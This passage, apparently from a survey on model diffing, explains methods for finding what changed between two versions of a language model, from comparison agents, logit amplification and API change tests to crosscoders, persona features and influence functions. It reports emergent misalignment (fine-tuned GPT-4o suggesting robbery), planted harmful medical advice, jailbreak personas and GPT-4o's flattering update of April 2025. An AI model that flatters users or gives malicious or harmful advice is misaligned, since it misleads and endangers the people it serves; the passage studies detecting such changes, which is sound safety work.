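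To test whether access to both models helps, the team gave a nearly identical agent only the altered model. They used subtler behaviours, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or Python code with the opposite indentation, because even the single-model agent often noticed the obvious ones. The agent with both models did better in almost every case. When code indentation changed for prompts that mentioned animals, this agent reported that one model indented by two spaces and the other by four, though it missed the connection with animals. The single-model agent reported that the model often called dogs and cats "Barnaby", which may be true but was unrelated to the change. Indenting by two spaces is normal, so it stands out only when compared with the other model's code.

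On real pairs of models, the agent found differences that people would be unlikely to write tests for. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to help with weapons or violence, it frequently added the number of a suicide helpline, while Gemini 3 Pro offered one only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a male hero, often named Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the sex and the name. The team says its findings held up in spot checks. These examples are more interesting than the typical finding, because another model picked the three most interesting findings for each pair from nearly 50.

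### The assumption that both methods missed

Both teams tested their methods on a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained, for an earlier study, to assume that the user is a woman. Three of those researchers also worked on Kempf and colleagues' paper. Kempf and colleagues' two pipelines and DeepMind's agent all missed this assumption. Both teams' methods instead reported that the altered model gave shorter, less detailed answers. The DeepMind team checked several of its agent's findings, and they seemed to be true.

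Kempf and colleagues looked into why their pipelines failed. The altered model did assume a female user when they asked it what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But they judged that only 57 of their 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to reveal an assumption about the user's sex. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both the original and the altered model. Each model assumed a female user in less than 7% of its answers, with no significant difference between them. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. Their judge was also inconsistent. It classified one answer as assuming a female user because of the phrase "especially for women", but classified another answer with the same phrase as neutral. They conclude that the behaviour barely appeared on their prompts, and that prompts designed to bring it out might still reveal it.

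According to DeepMind, training had changed the model in many other ways, some more noticeable than the intended one. The team therefore attributes the failure to the test model rather than the agent.

Kempf and colleagues' explanation is convincing for a fixed set of prompts, because they tested it, but less convincing for the agent, which could have asked about wedding clothes and didn't. DeepMind's explanation fits the agent better, since each run ends with a single difference and shorter answers show up on almost any prompt. This is still a weakness in the agent, because OpenAI's main ChatGPT updates combine many adjustments, and the change an investigator cares about will often appear alongside more obvious ones. One remedy might be to tell the agent which differences it has already found, as VibeCheck does in its later rounds.

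### Amplifying a difference

A harmful behaviour may also be too rare to show up in a few thousand answers. The probabilities that both versions give to each possible next token provide more information than the answers alone, and the developer can always read them.

Kempf and colleagues used these probabilities to find "fork tokens", the points in an answer where two models disagree most. They divided the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of disagreement, by the models' combined uncertainty, so that points where both models were just uncertain would not rank highly. They then had both models continue from each fork. On the two Gemini releases, this mostly revealed differences in formatting. For example, one release wrote equations with single dollar signs and the other with double ones.

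Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that specialises in interpretability, describes a way to exaggerate the difference instead. Before a language model calculates probabilities, it gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit. The method computes

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

for every token, picks the next token using the amplified logits, and repeats until the answer is complete. The result is roughly how the model would behave if the update had gone further in the same direction.

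Suppose the only options are "call" (an ambulance) and "rest". The old version gives them logits of 4.0 and 1.0, so "rest" has a probability of about 5%. The new version gives them logits of 3.5 and 1.5, which raises that probability to 12%. With α = 1, the amplified logits are 3.0 and 2.0, and the probability of "rest" is 27%. With α = 3, they are 2.0 and 3.0, and the probability is 73%. Amplification makes obvious a shift that might otherwise have taken hundreds of samples to notice.

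Goodfire tested this on a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For the prompt "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?", about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful without amplification and about 1 in 30 with it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need roughly 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones. A language model judged which answers were harmful, and it seems to have been strict. One answer it flagged suggested building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

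Another experiment tested a model called OLMo 2 1B before, during and after reinforcement learning. The model refused the same harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before training, but complied about once in 100 afterwards. When training was only 5% complete, ordinary sampling still produced 50,000 refusals, but the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. A developer could have used this result as an early warning, although one prompt is little evidence that such warnings are generally right.

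Goodfire stresses that amplification helps detect behaviours but does not measure how common they are. The experiments used values of α from 0.3 to 20, and too high a value makes the answers incoherent. An amplified model might also do things that neither real version would do, so a tester still has to look for the behaviour in the new version's ordinary answers.

### Detecting unannounced changes

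All these methods assume the investigator knows there are two versions. Companies that build products on somebody else's model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model, often don't know this, because the provider can update the model without telling them.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The user collects several answers to each of a set of prompts, either from the same API at two different times or from the API and a trusted copy of the model. She then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their preferred test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token. In simplified form, it computes

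distance = average similarity within the old answers + average similarity within the new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If two old answers to the same prompt match at 12 positions on average, two new ones also match at 12, and an old and a new one match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be near zero. To see whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the user can shuffle the old and new answers together many times, split them into two groups each time, and count how often the groups are at least that far apart.

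With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a range of known alterations, including lower numerical precision, with a median success rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each a service through which a company claimed to offer a specific Llama model from Meta. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. For one model, the answers from Perplexity's version differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

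Gao and colleagues' test is too expensive to repeat every hour on hundreds of endpoints. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper one. It sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because a server processes many users' requests together, so the test compares averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

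They monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and flagged 37 likely changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details. The 37 changes are therefore unconfirmed, though the threshold for flagging them was strict. The method also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which was true of 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

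Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by using what they call border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. With the randomness setting at zero, an ordinary prompt nearly always gets the same first token, but a border input sometimes gets one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one of the two appears.

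The monitor needs very few requests. If the model has not changed, three replies to a border input will all be the same about a quarter of the time. With five border inputs, the chance of this happening for all of them is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

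A test that finds no change is weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It cautions that passing does not certify that a service is honest, since the test covers only the prompts used. A chatbot could easily answer the prompt "x" exactly as before and still give different advice about chest pain. A test sensitive enough to notice one step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that no user would care about, so it is best used to decide when to start a more thorough comparison.

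### From a description to a cause

Even an accurate description of how a chatbot's answers changed doesn't identify the cause. If the April chatbot is more reassuring about mild symptoms, the cause could be new training examples or a line in the system prompt, and a judge could see the same answers either way.

Some changes don't involve the model's training or instructions. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. On another endpoint they monitored, the displayed tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests that the provider had altered only the tokenizer. Someone who saw only the text, without the probabilities, might have concluded that the provider had retrained the model.

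The topic on which a chatbot's answers change is also a poor guide to the cause. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, their test could detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia passages. So if a chatbot's medical advice changes, the developer may not have touched any medical data.

Differences also tend to occur together, and one may cause another. Kempf and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen model gave both shorter answers and more harmful advice. A short answer has less room for warnings, so brevity might have caused some of the harm, or the training might have caused both separately. The investigator could ask both versions for answers of the same length and see whether the difference in harm remains. Dunlap and colleagues describe a similar problem with preferences, where users may seem to like a model for being engaging when they really like it for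 being accurate.

Experiments of this kind can rule out some explanations. If the April chatbot is just as reassuring in long answers as in short ones, brevity is not the reason. But no set of prompts can show whether the developer rewarded reassuring answers or trained the chatbot on examples of them, because both could produce the same behaviour.

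## Finding what changed inside the model

An investigator with white-box access can run both versions on the same text and compare their activations. This can distinguish two updates that have the same effect on the answers but alter different things in the network. Even a small model computes thousands of numbers for every token, so it makes sense to find where the versions differ most before asking what the difference represents.

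### Comparing layers

A common way to compare layers is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a given layer, the investigator calculates how similar each pair of tokens is in the March version, does the same for April, and measures how well the two sets of similarities match:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the similarities of tokens i and j in March and April respectively, both calculated after subtracting the average activation. Suppose a layer gives three tokens the values −1, 0 and 1 in March. If the April values are −2, 0 and 2, CKA is 1, because the pattern is the same. CKA therefore doesn't detect an update that only multiplies all of a layer's activations by the same number. If the April values are instead 1, −2 and 1, CKA is 0.

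A low score shows that a layer has changed but not how. For more detail, the investigator can train the same kind of probe on the same messages at every layer of both versions. If a probe for urgency is 90% accurate at layer 20 in March but only 60% accurate in April, a simple classifier can no longer reliably read urgency from that layer. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), who also argue for comparative explanations in *Position*, suggest repeating this on checkpoints saved during training to map when and where the difference appeared.

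### A worked example with medical advice

Ciaperoni and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they located a change and then intervened on it. The old version was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers. The new version was a copy fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts that gave harmful medical advice, such as playing down symptoms and discouraging people from acting in time. The researchers gave both versions 15 requests for medical advice.

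They first applied feature attribution to both versions, using the old version's answer as the text to explain. In a representative prompt, "mild" and "headache" had more influence in the new version than in the old one. They then compared the layers using CKA and found that the early layers were much the same in both versions but the last three had diverged, the third-to-last most of all.

Next they patched that layer. Each time the new version was about to produce a token, they ran the old version on the same text and copied its activations from the third-to-last layer into the same layer of the new version. The new version's answers became more similar in meaning to the old version's, as measured by a small model that compares sentences.

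For steering, they had GPT-5.2 expand the 15 prompts to 400 and collected both versions' answers. They trained a probe on the new version's activations at the same layer to tell the two sets of answers apart, and it was more than 95% accurate on held-out answers. At every step, they then replaced the activations h with h − 15w, where w is the probe's direction. In the example they print, this turned clearly unsafe advice into more reasonable advice.

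The patching result suggests that the last two layers don't produce the bad advice by themselves, but not that the third-to-last layer does. The activations at any layer contain the results of all the layers before it, so this patch discarded nearly everything the new version had computed and kept only its last two layers. The new version's answers would probably have moved towards the old version's even if the change had begun in a much earlier layer. Patching every layer in turn would help to show where the change builds up.

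The researchers also did not run the reverse test they suggest, which is to copy the new version's activations into the old version and see whether it starts giving bad advice. Without that test, nobody knows whether the difference at that layer is enough to cause the behaviour.

Similarity in meaning is also a poor measure of safety. "See a doctor today" and "You needn't see a doctor today" could easily score as similar because they are about the same subject. The probe may have learned to detect the length or tone of the new version's answers rather than their danger. The experiment used only 15 prompts and one small model, so it usefully demonstrates how the methods fit together but is weak evidence about why this model changed.

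### Crosscoders

A developer can't tell what to fix just from knowing that two versions differ in their last three layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to describe the difference in terms of features. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder but learns a single list of features for both versions.

Both versions process the same text, and the crosscoder receives the activations of one layer from each, h_A and h_B. From these it computes a single strength fᵢ for each feature, which is zero for most features on any given token. Each feature has two directions, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ, and the crosscoder uses the same strengths to rebuild both sets of activations:

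h_A ≈ f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + f₃d₃ᴬ + …

h_B ≈ f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + f₃d₃ᴮ + …

Training adjusts the crosscoder to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

|h_A − rebuilt h_A|² + |h_B − rebuilt h_B|² + λ Σ fᵢ(|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

The first two terms penalise errors in rebuilding each version. The last term, weighted by λ, is the sparsity penalty. It rises with the strength of each active feature and the lengths of its two directions.

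A feature that only the new version uses should need no direction in the old one. Researchers therefore compare the two lengths, known as decoder norms:

relative decoder norm = |dᵢᴮ| ÷ (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|)

A feature with a value near 0.5 is shared by both versions, one with a value near 1 is specific to version B, and one with a value near 0 is specific to version A. If the feature "medical emergency" has length 1.9 in March (A) and 0.1 in April (B), its relative norm is 0.05, and the April version has apparently lost it.

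Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some features specific to the base model represented conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. The researchers acknowledge that they hand-picked their examples and could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific features.

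Most shared features pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate. These features could matter more than the new ones for explaining an update, because an update may well change how a chatbot uses the concept of urgency without removing it.

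The method can also compare more than two versions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies crosscoders to snapshots saved during pre-training to track how features emerge and develop.

### Features that only look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature look new even though both models have it.

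One problem is that the crosscoder's penalty can shrink a direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 2 units to the new version's activations and 0.4 to the old version's, with a strength of 1 and a penalty weight of λ = 1. Keeping a direction of length 0.4 for the old version would reconstruct its activations perfectly but add 0.4 to the penalty. Dropping the direction leaves a squared error of only 0.4² = 0.16. The crosscoder therefore learns no direction for the old version, and the update appears to have created a feature that was already there but weaker.

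The crosscoder can also split one concept into two features. If urgency has length 1 in both versions and a strength of 1, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features, one used only by the old version and one used only by the new, also add 2 in total. Because the penalty is the same, the crosscoder may learn the two separate features. An investigator would then wrongly conclude that the update removed one concept and added another.

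Minder and colleagues devised a check called latent scaling. It takes a feature that supposedly belongs only to the new version and finds the multiple, β, of that feature that best fits each version's activations. The result is the ratio

ν = β for the old version ÷ β for the new version

A value near 0 means the feature really is specific to the new version, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the example with 0.4 and 2 units, ν would be about 0.2. To find out what went wrong, the researchers calculate the ratio separately for two parts of the activations. A shrunken feature would show up in the part the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and a split feature would show up in the part it did rebuild.

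They tested this on Google's Gemma 2 2B by comparing the base model with the chat model Google made from it. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that appeared to belong only to the chat model, meaning the base model's direction for the feature was at most a fifth as long as the chat model's. Most of these failed the check. The worst affected were also the hardest to interpret, which may partly explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not make sense of many of theirs.

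This can be fixed by replacing the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes length, so it has no pressure to shrink a weak direction. The rule also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because that uses two of the limited places instead of one. With BatchTopK, the crosscoder found fewer features that looked specific to the chat model, but most were genuine.

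Many of those features were also easy to understand. One was active when the user stated something false. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?". A feature related to refusals was active on a hostile remark about French people but not on a question about building a bomb, so the model seems to represent different reasons for refusing separately. About 40% of the features were mainly active on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

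The researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the chat model's features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. At the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer and 59% over whole answers.

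Over whole answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. An investigator could therefore read every feature on the list and still miss much of what makes the versions behave differently. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. *fmxcoders* gives another reason to be cautious about decoder norms. In crosscoders that compare layers instead of models, the norms suggest that features spread evenly across the layers, but on average only one or two layers drive each feature's activity.

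### A separate place for each model's features

BatchTopK leaves the opposite bias. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations but takes up only one place in the crosscoder, so the crosscoder tends to learn shared features first and miss features that matter to only one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tend to be active on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

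In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the crosscoder's list of features into three parts before training. One part is only for model A, one is only for model B, and one is shared. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own part and the shared part. A feature in A's part has no direction in B, so errors in rebuilding B cannot turn it into a shared feature.

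They first tested this dedicated-feature crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It found more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms, including shared concepts that it placed in an exclusive part. They argue that this tradeoff is good for a safety audit, because someone can check a false alarm but not a feature missing from the list.

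They then compared real models with different architectures, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. Steering tested whether the exclusive features they found most interesting affect the models' answers:

| Feature | Found in | When amplified | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen and DeepSeek | Strongly pro-government statements | More truthful answers about Tiananmen Square, which Qwen normally refuses to discuss |
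| American exceptionalism | Llama | Claims of American superiority | No clear effect |
| Refusal on copyright grounds | GPT-OSS | Refuses to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts song lyrics, but mostly makes them up |

The evidence for the American feature is weaker than for the other two. Amplifying it produced patriotic text, but suppressing it had no clear effect, so there is little evidence that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it. The copyright feature is the best example of an unexpected discovery. Earlier work on censorship in Chinese models had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but they did not know about this one.

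As a further check on exclusivity, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations to translate features from one to the other. If steering with the translated feature had a different effect from the original, they counted the feature as more exclusive. All the main features in the table got the highest score. This means that Llama has no equivalent direction with the same effect, though it may still contain information about the Chinese Communist Party's views.

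Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four. The runs varied both the size of the exclusive parts, with three sizes tested, and the random starting point. The American feature appeared in two of the three runs that used the same size. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three of the five runs. An auditor who trains one crosscoder should therefore expect to miss some real differences.

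She would also have a lot to read, because the crosscoder had 131,072 features and even 5% of them is over 6,500. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most features in the exclusive parts don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They used automatic labels to pick out potentially worrying ones, then tested those by steering. This makes the search manageable, but a misleading label could hide an important feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken present the tool as a first screening step, which seems right.

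### Reading the differences directly

When one version is a fine-tuned copy of the other, a simpler approach is to subtract their activations. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, describe a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They run both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and average the difference at each of the first five tokens:

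δ = average of (new activation − old activation)

To interpret δ, the researchers insert it into the model while the model is repeating words, and see which words it brings up. They also add it to the new version's activations while the model answers everyday requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, δ brought up words such as "stocks" and "investments". With δ added, that model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "Triple the risk to make returns?" Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and its δ brought up "cat" and "kitty".

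The researchers tested the method on 33 models with planted changes, built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. When an agent running on GPT-5 had the method's results and could send five prompts to both versions, it identified the general aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the results, but with 50 prompts, it did so in 39%. It gave a detailed and mostly correct account in 30% of cases with the results and 1% without them.

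Such clear traces probably come from overfitting. If every training text is about cake, the model can predict the texts slightly better by representing cake all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the part of the new version's activations along δ with the old version's. Predictions of the training texts got worse in all three models, and predictions of unrelated text improved in two of them. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the training.

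Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. This seriously limits the method's use for explaining a large update to a chatbot, and success on planted changes can exaggerate how well a method would do on real ones. The method may still work if a developer adds a narrow dataset at the end of training. The agent did about as well as before when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though that difference also included all of the chat training.

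Another option is to train a sparse autoencoder on the differences themselves, so that every feature represents something that changed. Jacob and Santiago tried this on Gemma 2 2B in a two-week project and posted the results on LessWrong, an online forum. To choose features by their effect on the output, they found a point in an answer where the base and chat models predicted very different next tokens, then calculated which feature would bring the base model's predictions closest to the chat model's.

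In one case, the chat model was refusing an inappropriate translation request. The base model gave a quotation mark a 99% probability as the next token, which usually led to a translation. Steering the base model with the chosen feature made "you", the chat model's choice, 90% likely and halved the gap between the two models' predictions. Another feature mainly prevented the phrase "or concerns". After a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions", a hybrid of the two models continued with that phrase in 42% of runs, but in only 2% when the feature was added. Someone who reads only the texts on which a feature is active could easily miss this effect. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the examples don't show how often the method works.

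### Persona features

OpenAI has produced some of the best evidence linking an internal difference to a change in behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer can make it malicious in general, an effect that Betley and colleagues had discovered using insecure code. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice about a single subject. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a version trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

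They did not need a crosscoder, because brief fine-tuning should leave most of a model's features intact. They trained one sparse autoencoder, with 2.1 million features, on the middle layer of GPT-4o and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. They then narrowed down the features as follows:

1. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activity had increased. They kept the top 1,000.
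2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers while no more than 10% of its answers were incoherent.
3. They steered the fine-tuned models away from each of the ten to see whether the malicious answers became less common.
4. They labelled the ten by reading the texts on which each was most active.

The most powerful feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a new personality. Several other features concerned sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and that training on bad advice strengthened the characters who would give it. Because those characters also behave badly in other ways, the model did too.

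The main evidence for this is that steering worked in both directions. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. The subtraction is an especially useful check because the researchers had selected the ten features for their effect on the original model. In the main comparison, the increase in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the malicious models from the others.

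A developer who monitored the feature could also have discovered bad training data before it affected the models' answers. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples, the feature was noticeably more active once 5% were incorrect, while the models still gave no malicious answers in the tests. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

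No single persona explains all of the misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona produced more suggestions of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. None of the fine-tuned models misbehaved in quite the same way as a model steered with any one feature. The developer also didn't need this explanation to repair the model. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers from a model that had learned them from insecure code.

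Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) have since found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Steering with a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for likely sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the personas come from pre-training.

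Wang and colleagues point out that their task was fairly easy because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could detect it automatically and had prompts that brought it out. They also ranked the features on the fine-tuning texts instead of those prompts, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But they then steered with each feature and counted malicious answers, and an investigator who doesn't yet know what has gone wrong wouldn't know what to count.

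### What steering can prove

Steering shows that pushing a model's activations along some direction is enough to change its answers, but not that the update changed them that way. Wang and colleagues found ten features that could each make GPT-4o malicious, so steering alone can't identify which of them the training relied on. Their explanation is convincing because the features also became more active after training and suppressing them reduced the behaviour.

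Suppression can mislead too. Suppose the April chatbot tells people with chest pain to rest because of a new line in the system prompt. Pushing its activations towards alarm might well restore the advice to call an ambulance, even though training did not cause the change. The size of the push also matters. If an update raised a feature's activity by 1 unit, but the advice changes only after an increase of 20 units, that feature is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A fairer test would set the feature in the new version back to its old level and measure how much of the old behaviour returns.

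A strong push in almost any direction may disturb a model, so researchers also need a comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that a causal claim about personas requires a matched random control, in which the same kind of intervention is made along randomly chosen directions. Wang and colleagues' 990 rejected features are a rough substitute, since pushing the model along them had less effect. The 2026 paper also identifies its persona directions before any harmful training, which is better evidence that they are a cause of the change and not just a description of it.

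Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. They have not compared the two versions of GPT-4o, which only OpenAI could do, and Anthropic says that nobody has yet applied their method to frontier models. In preliminary experiments, they also had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned copy, which is much closer to the GPT-4o case than comparing Llama with Qwen.

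Another reason for doubt is that GPT-4o could presumably flatter people before the update, so flattery might well have been a shared feature that became more active. In that case, a search of the features exclusive to the new version would have missed it. Wang and colleagues' method of ranking features by their increase in activity seems better suited to this case, provided the prompts gave the model an opportunity to flatter. Even then, somebody at OpenAI would have had to notice the feature among hundreds and decide that it justified delaying the release.

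## Tracing a change to its cause in training or deployment

If flattery features had become more active in the new GPT-4o, OpenAI would still have needed to find out why. The table below lists the main possible causes in the chest-pain case, with a test for each.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Retrain the model with neutral examples in their place | The old advice returns |
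| Reward signal | Score pairs of answers to the same message, then retrain without the signal | The signal favours reassuring answers, and the old advice returns without it |
| System prompt | Run the April weights with the March prompt | The old advice returns |
| Routing | Send the same message directly to each model | Only one of the models advises rest |
| Serving fault | Run the same weights on different hardware or software | The advice differs |

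Outsiders can rarely run any of these tests on a commercial chatbot.

### Changing one part at a time

A rollback restores the whole earlier version. If the old advice returns, something in the update was responsible, but the developer doesn't know which part. She can find out more by swapping single parts between the versions. Suppose she runs each set of weights with each system prompt and records how often the chatbot recommends urgent care:

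| | March prompt | April prompt |
|---|---|---|
| March weights | 90% | 50% |
| April weights | 85% | 20% |

The new prompt alone lowers the rate by 40 points, and the new weights alone lower it by 5. Together they lower it by 70, which is 25 points more than the sum of their separate effects. There is no single correct way to divide those 25 points between the prompt and the weights. A developer who had tested the new weights only with the old prompt would have seen a 5-point fall and might have approved them.

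If the weights are at least partly responsible, checkpoints saved during training can narrow down which stage caused the change. If the model already recommends rest at the end of supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning that follows can't have introduced the behavior, although it may have strengthened it. Checkpoints are less informative when the developer introduces several datasets at once.

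Retraining without the suspect examples gives the most direct evidence of whether they caused the change. The developer should replace them with neutral examples, to keep the amount of training the same, and repeat the comparison from several random starting points. If two runs on identical data differ by six points, a five-point recovery could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues did something similar by varying the share of incorrect advice, but their fine-tuning was brief, whereas repeating a commercial chatbot's whole post-training for each suspect set of examples would be slow and expensive.

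### Influence functions

Data attribution methods try to estimate which training examples were responsible for a behaviour without retraining the model for each one. The classic method uses influence functions, which statisticians developed long before chatbots. Let f be a measure of the behaviour, such as the probability that the chatbot advises rest, and let z be one of n training examples. The estimate is

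change in f if z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's error on the example, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of that error with respect to the weights. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training error for each weight changes as any weight changes. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives an estimate of how far the weights would move if the model were trained without the example. Multiplying by ∇f then converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

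For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and is trained on five answers with reassurance scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The error on an answer with score z is ½(θ − z)². Training sets θ to the average score, 3. H is 1, and the gradient for the last answer is 3 − 7 = −4. If f is θ, the formula predicts that removing this answer will change f by −4 ÷ 5 = −0.8, to 2.2. Retraining on the other four gives 2.0. The estimate is off by 0.2 because one answer in five is a large share of the data, and it improves as each answer's share shrinks.

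The method takes an enormous amount of computation and memory for a language model. With 8 billion weights, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries and would take about 128 million terabytes to store at two bytes per entry. Researchers therefore approximate H, for example by treating each layer separately. They also need a gradient for every candidate example, which takes about as much computation as training on that example once, so they usually narrow the candidates first.

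The formula also assumes that training has made the average error as low as possible, which is rarely true of large networks. And it treats each example separately. If two datasets both teach the chatbot to reassure people, removing either one alone may change almost nothing, so an investigator could wrongly rule out both.

The formula is even less suited to reward signals, because it assumes a fixed list of training examples, and in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. If the developer changes a reward early on, the model will write different answers later, and the training algorithm will score those instead. A method that removes examples from a finished list doesn't account for these new answers.

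Researchers can also look for likely sources of an internal feature already linked to the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched for the sources of persona features and found stories about villains. Their search connected a behaviour that appears in post-training to pre-training data, which a search of the fine-tuning data alone would have missed. But this kind of search only finds candidates. To show that a model needs the stories about villains to develop the persona, researchers would have to pre-train a model without them.

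### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

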